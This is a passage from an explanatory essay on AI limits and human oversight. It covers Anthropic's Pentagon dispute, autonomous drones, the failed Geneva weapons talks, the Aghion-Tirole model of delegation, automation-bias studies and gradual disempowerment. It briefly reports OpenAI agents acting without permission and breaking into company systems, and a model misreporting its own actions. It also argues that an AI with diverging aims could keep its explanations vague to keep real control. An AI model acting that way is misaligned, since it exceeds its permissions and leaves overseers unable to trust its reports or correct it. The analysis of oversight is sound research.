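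The rule has probably been easy to keep because it forbids little. It makes particular officials responsible for the decision to use an autonomous weapon but lets the weapon select the target. Because the rule is only department policy, a secretary of defense can change it without congressional approval.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic had a stricter limit. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. That September, the Pentagon insisted on having Claude for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a later court filing in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

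The department refused these terms. On 4 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices, each under a different law, that labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Officials have traditionally used this label for foreign adversaries. The label stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the department has been removing Claude from its own systems. Other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

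In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down one of the two notices, ruling that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that she found officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for its "arrogance". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other notice by two votes to one.

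The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that only its actions matter under the law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law treats a contractor's open and honest restrictions as a supply chain risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse.

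The dispute is partly about a residual control right. The Pentagon wanted to decide on every lawful use of Claude, including uses nobody had foreseen when the two sides signed the contract. Anthropic wanted to keep two decisions for itself. Katsas worried about actual control, because a developer that trains restrictions into a model can prevent some uses whatever the contract allows.

Anthropic has kept the two restrictions since March despite losing a government customer and some of that customer's suppliers. Of the limits in this group that a company has held for more than a few weeks, these have been the most expensive. But they don't stop the Pentagon from getting an autonomous weapon, because it can buy a model from another developer. One of Amodei's reasons, that present AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, will also weaken as the systems improve and may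 eventually no longer apply.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

The war in Ukraine shows how quickly autonomy can become an advantage in combat. Human pilots steer most small attack drones by radio, and both sides jam the signal. Drone makers have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last part of the flight without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

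Wartime figures like these are hard to check, but even if they are too high, armies have a clear incentive to use the software. To hit 100 targets, an army needs about 667 drones at a success rate of 15%, but about 133 at 75%. An army that refused the software would have to build and launch five times as many drones for the same result.

In this arrangement a human still chooses the target. The next step would be a drone that searches for targets by itself, which would be useful where jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found one. Outsiders would struggle to tell when an army had taken that step, because the two kinds of drone can look identical. Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how involved humans were in a particular attack.

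### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

Armies could give up autonomous weapons more safely if their enemies did the same. For 13 years, governments have discussed limits on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

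The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a binding agreement. Member states gave a group of experts two more years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted at the UN the month before to call for negotiations.

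The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member, including those with the most to lose from a ban, can block a proposal. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports. A country can use more autonomy in a war and support a ban without contradiction, provided that the ban would also bind its enemy.

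The willing countries could write a treaty without the others, as they did for landmines in 1997. That treaty also shows how such a limit can fail. Russia never joined it, and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave. Each had kept the ban for more than a decade, but they had come to think they might need mines against Russia. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

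### Why some limits lasted longer than others

| Limit | Recent incident behind it | Cost of keeping it | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | None | A halt of unknown length while rivals continued | Dropped in February |
| OpenAI's two training pauses | Agents acted without permission | About two weeks and 11 days of partial delay | Training resumed |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failed internal tests | Income from one model | No sign of a release |
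| Anthropic's two limits on military use | None | Pentagon and contractor business | Kept, with a court case continuing |

A recent accident evidently makes it easier for a company to stop. After the break-in, OpenAI's managers could point to particular flaws and say when they had fixed them. Anthropic's pledge concerned a catastrophe that hadn't happened, and nobody could say in advance how long it would take to make a model safe enough. OpenAI was also protecting itself, since the agents had compromised its own systems, and a company has less reason to stop when the damage would fall on strangers.

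The size of the expected loss matters at least as much. Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Stopping all work for two weeks would use up about 15% of that lead, while stopping for a year would leave it nine months behind. OpenAI's pauses set it back less than a full stop would have, because its other research continued. Anthropic's military restrictions were expensive, but the company could still sell Claude to everyone else and train its next model.

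Outside verification was weak in every case, so it can't explain why some limits lasted and others didn't. But it may explain why no rival stopped in return. A competitor can't see how much training OpenAI has paused, and a general can't see whether enemy drones wait for human approval. The auditors promised in the White House Accord might make the companies' limits easier to verify, if they can inspect training and publish what they find, but no such arrangement exists for drones.

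It was also easy for OpenAI to stop because it could start again whenever it liked. A company that needed permission from a regulator or a competitor to resume would be much more reluctant to pause. Being free to resume makes short pauses more likely, but such pauses are a poor guide to whether limits meant to last would hold.

OpenAI's pauses are compatible with almost any view of what the company would do under years of pressure. Even a limit with a 90% chance of collapsing within a year, with the risk spread evenly over the year, would survive any particular two weeks about 92% of the time. A ban on AI ownership would have to last for decades, and even a 5% chance of collapse each year would leave it only about a one-in-five chance of surviving for 30 years. Anthropic's military restrictions have lasted nine months since the Pentagon began to punish the company for them, which is better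 evidence than a two-week pause but still a very short time.

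## Can people keep the legal rights and still lose control in practice?

A legal limit on AI systems can hold for decades without keeping people in charge. A company's owners may have the right to overrule an AI system but never do it, because they don't know enough to disagree with it. The system then has much of the actual control of the company, even though the owners keep formal control. A ban on legal personhood for AI systems wouldn't prevent this, because the system doesn't need to own anything to have that control. Some Roman slaves similarly controlled funds that legally belonged to their masters.

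### How the right to decide loses its effect

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a boss who has the full right to decide often defers to a subordinate. In its model, an agent works for a principal, such as an owner or a board, and together they can carry out at most one project. They may prefer different projects, and at the start neither can tell the good ones from the bad.

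1. Both investigate. The principal learns what each project would bring with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e.
2. If the agent has learned this, it recommends its own favourite.
3. If the principal has learned it, the principal picks the project that suits the principal best, whatever the agent recommends.
4. If only the agent has learned it, the principal approves the recommendation. Choosing blindly could be disastrous, while the agent's favourite can be expected to bring the principal some profit.
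5. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing.

The agent therefore decides with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose people examine 10% of an AI system's decisions, and the system has a usable proposal in 95% of cases. The system then decides 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of all cases, people decide 10%, and nothing happens in the remaining 4.5%.

If the law gave the system the right to decide, its share would rise only to 95%. The right makes a difference only when both sides know enough to choose and could disagree, which happens in 9.5% of cases. But these percentages count all decisions equally. An owner who examines the largest 10% of payments may control most of the money.

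Owners who haven't investigated can also do better than approve everything. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the projects would lose money, and the agent can prove which one, the principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. Similarly, before a company signs a contract, it could require an AI system to prove that the contract stays within a budget. This works for dangers that the owner can name in advance, provided the system can't fake the proof.

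### What more checking would cost

People could keep more control by examining more decisions. Suppose an owner's best choice is worth $100 per decision, and the system's proposals are worth $90 on average. Examining a decision takes 15 minutes and always reveals the best choice. For 1,000 decisions, the results are:

| Share examined | Share the system settles | Value before review costs | Hours of review |
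|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.5% | $86,950 | 25 |
| 50% | 47.5% | $92,750 | 125 |
| 90% | 9.5% | $98,550 | 225 |

Going from 10% to 50% brings in another $5,800 for 100 hours of work, so it pays if a reviewer costs less than $58 an hour. If the system improves and its proposals are worth $98 on average, another hour of review brings in only $27.60. An owner who pays reviewers $40 an hour would then dismiss them, although the owner's rights have not changed.

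In Aghion and Tirole's model, checking a decision is worth (1 − αe)B to the principal. B is the value of the principal's best choice, α is the share of that value the principal can expect from the agent's preferred choice, and e measures how well informed the agent is. Checking is therefore worth less when the agent is better informed or shares more of the principal's aims. The model also assumes that each further check takes more effort than the last, so a principal usually checks some decisions rather than all or none.

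Another drawback of checking in the model is that an agent who expects to be overruled has less to gain from investigating, and so makes less effort. People often complain that managers who interfere have this effect on employees, but it isn't clear that an AI system would slacken in the same way. If it doesn't, companies have one less reason to leave AI systems alone than to leave employees alone.

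But two features of modern business reduce how closely people review decisions. A manager with many subordinates can examine less of what each one does, and a company can give one person hundreds of AI agents to supervise. Decisions also lose value while people think about them. When a product will soon be obsolete, the principal in the model approves the proposal after only a brief look, or without looking at all.

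The agent may also not want to help its boss become better informed. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate gains from a better-informed boss only if the boss's favourite project gives the subordinate more than a certain fraction of what its own favourite would. That fraction equals the probability that the subordinate has a proposal. If an AI system has a proposal 95% of the time, the boss's favourite must give it more than 95% of what its own would, so their aims must be very close. A system with other aims would have a reason to keep its explanations vague. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done.

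### People who approve what a machine proposes

The model assumes that someone who examines a decision learns whether it is correct. But experiments suggest that people often miss mistakes in a machine's advice even when they examine it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students monitored the gauges of a simulated aircraft. Some of them had a computer that warned them of problems and recommended what to do. These students responded to only 59% of the events that the computer failed to mention, while students without a computer responded to 97%. They also followed most of the computer's wrong recommendations, although they knew that the gauges were always right. The participants were students rather than pilots, and their mistakes could not cause a real crash.

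Experts do better, but not enough to be reassuring. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
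| A lot | 82% | 46% |

The largest recent test was in programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are safe. So Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

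People refused the dangerous command in 13.6% of cases. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier that Anthropic uses to block risky commands caught 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 to 943.

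These results call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to stop asking for permission, and because the testers had no code of their own to lose. But the decline over a session is what one would expect of tired people anywhere. Users took requests to approve a whole plan more seriously, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented. People may keep more control by answering a few important questions than by answering hundreds of small ones.

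Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, is more critical of laws that rely on human approval. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found little evidence that people can provide the required oversight. He also argued that the policies do harm, because they make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let the agency and the seller blame the person who approved the algorithm's advice. Green proposes that an agency first justify its use of an algorithm and show by experiment that the planned oversight works, then submit the justification and the evidence to democratic review.

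His proposal would be demanding for a business that changes its software every month, but an experiment like Anthropic's is easy to run. An employer or a hospital could slip known mistakes into its reviewers' queue and count how many they catch.

### Laws that require a human

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk uses include hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, according to the copy of the text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website.

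Article 14 gives people the means to intervene, but it doesn't generally require them to examine each decision. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it will help to the extent that it makes decisions easier to examine. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the law focuses too much on developers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause automation bias. They also doubt that regulators can enforce a duty to enable people to stay aware of this bias. Even a reviewer who is aware of it may approve every case when they have forty to review in an hour.

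Nobody has had to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect a week earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. For AI in products such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow national authorities.

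California has a narrower rule, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on the system "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision, and the employer must tell the employee that this happened. The employer can't use output that the reviewer finds wrong or misleading.

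The reviewer may corroborate the decision with the same data that the system used. Andon Labs' dismissal of its habitually late worker would probably satisfy this rule, since its human reviewers could check the time records. They would be able to tell if the system had invented the late arrivals, but would be much less able to tell if it had picked the wrong employees to investigate.

Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. If a proper review costs an employer $30, skipping it saves money whenever the chance of paying the penalty is below 6%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which makes skipping riskier. Once the other side has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it complied. But the law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes, so employers and workers will probably argue first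 over what that word means.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. That bill also covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Under this law, an AI system in California can therefore still decide whom to hire and how to assign shifts without a human confirming its decisions.

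### How much do people already hand over?

Few Americans told Rutgers that they would let AI make final decisions unsupervised, but people who use agents for programming work behave differently. Anthropic studied millions of interactions with its models and found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 or more sessions, it was over 40%, according to a summary at jc-aiwiki.

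*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reprinted in The Greek Courier, reports that the longest 0.1% of AI agents' uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out. The study concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. If so, users could give them a good deal more freedom without waiting for a better model.

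Experienced users still paid attention, interrupting Claude in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it only a few times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as stepping in when something seemed unusual. In a similar arrangement, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the agent acts without asking, and the principal can stop it later but loses something by doing so. This saves the principal time, but it only works for mistakes the principal notices soon enough.

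Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action and Claude asks the user mainly when it gets stuck. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude does nine times as much work between interruptions in this mode. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

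A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told Claude to stop asking about a type of command. The classifier adds oversight for these users, but that oversight comes from another AI system built by the same company.

Mistakes in code are unusually easy to correct, because people can test it and restore an earlier version. Money is harder to get back. Visa and Mastercard both announced payment systems for AI agents in April 2025, and Google followed in September with a protocol that more than 60 organisations supported. Google's protocol lets a user approve a particular purchase or sign an instruction in advance, such as to buy concert tickets for less than $200 when they go on sale. With an instruction signed in advance, the agent can complete the purchase without the user present.

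The money still belongs to the user, and a signed limit caps the loss. Within that limit, the agent decides whatever the instruction left open, such as which seller to use. This resembles the residual control right, except that the user can withdraw it. Payment companies' announcements contain little information about how many people use these systems, so they are better evidence of what businesses expect than of how much control people have given up.

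### Gradual disempowerment

Each of these users can stop delegating, but people might still lose control as a group without anyone deciding to give it up. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen if AI systems simply became better value than people in most jobs. It wouldn't require a sudden takeover, a conspiracy of machines or a jump in what they can do, and the systems wouldn't need to own anything.

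Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, boycotting or going on strike. Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these institutions need people. Workers earn about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A company has to pay workers and please customers. If machines do the work, the company no longer needs the workers, and the workers have less money to spend.

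Governments also depend on people. Their revenue comes largely from taxes on people's work, and they need soldiers and officials, who could refuse orders. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Machines would also supply more of the art, the arguments and even the companionship, and what spread through the culture would depend less on what people made or meant.

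Competition would keep people losing control. A company that insisted on human approval would lose to one that didn't. Young people would stop training for jobs that machines might soon do, leaving employers even more dependent on machines. Companies that profited from AI could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, and the resulting laws would let them replace more people. Anyone who tried to protect workers through politics would face the same companies' influence there.

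Kulveit and colleagues distinguish losing influence from becoming poor. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60. AI then raises output to 1,000, but wages fall to 6% of it. Workers still earn 60 and may live as well as before, but they have less influence over the economy because their wages can buy only 6% of its output, down from 60%. If demand from data centres then raises the price of land and energy, the same 60 buys less food and housing. In the worst case, people could not afford to live, and Kulveit and colleagues regard human extinction as a possible result.

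Oil-rich states are an imperfect test of the claim about governments, because they can do without much of their citizens' tax money. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and found no sign that oil made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. But even Norway's government needs Norwegians to staff its schools, police and army, so no oil state has become as independent of its citizens as Kulveit and colleagues imagine.

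### Why owners might stay in control

One reply is that owners lose nothing by leaving decisions unread if the AI system decides as they would have. A system that does what its owner would want extends the owner's control, much as a good lawyer extends a client's. Arbel and colleagues observe that sparing people from decisions is the point of delegating. In Aghion and Tirole's model, if the agent and the principal always prefer the same project, the principal loses nothing by approving everything the agent proposes.

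Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a more general version of this argument in 2019. If people have AI systems that are as capable as any others and do what their owners want, people can use them to copy whatever strategy a hostile system might use to gain money or influence, and so keep roughly the share of power they started with. Christiano listed many ways this could fail, for example if faithful systems cost more to build or run.

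Kulveit and colleagues don't think faithful AI systems are enough to keep people in control. A thousand companies may each have a perfectly obedient system and use it to lobby against the taxes that everyone else depends on. Keeping the share they started with also does little for people who own no shares and live on a wage. The reply is much stronger for shareholders than for the public, whom the state would have to protect.

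The state can still tax AI-run companies, dissolve them or require them to employ people, and owners can still dismiss an AI manager without giving a reason. But using these powers costs money. If replacing an AI system would cost a company $5 million, its owners will put up with any behaviour that costs them less than that. If the company has since dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work, replacement might cost $50 million, and the system can go against the owners' wishes until it causes ten times the losses before the owners act.

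Delegation is easiest to reverse while alternatives exist. Competition between developers helps, because an owner who is unhappy with one AI system can switch to another. But switching still leaves the decisions to an AI, and a company can take them back only if it has people who are able to make them.

Some evidence suggests that people lose such skills quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed to the fall. More encouragingly, OpenAI kept working without its frontier models during its September pause, though it still had its older models and its employees are unusually good programmers.

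### What would tell the two sides apart?

Both sides expect the human share of decisions to fall, so a fall would not settle which side is right. Cases where owners or voters want something that an AI-run business doesn't provide would be more informative. If boards regularly replace AI managers after bad decisions, and the cost of doing so stays level as companies use more AI, the owners' rights still give them control. If boards complain for years but change nothing because they can't run the company any other way, Kulveit and colleagues are right, at least about those companies.

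For governments, gradual disempowerment could be tested in states where taxes on wages make up a shrinking share of revenue. If those states kept raising taxes on AI profits when voters asked, and spent the money on voters, that would count against it. If their services got worse and their governments broke election promises while other states did better, that would count in its favour. Labour's share of income has been fairly stable for a century, so this evidence may not appear until the change is well under way.

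Companies can already test whether their people are in control. They can plant errors to see whether reviewers notice, and run a department without AI for a week to see whether anyone still knows how to do the work. A bank that passed both tests every year could reasonably say that its people were in control. If it stopped testing because a week without AI had become too expensive, that expense would give its owners a rough idea of what it would cost to take control back.
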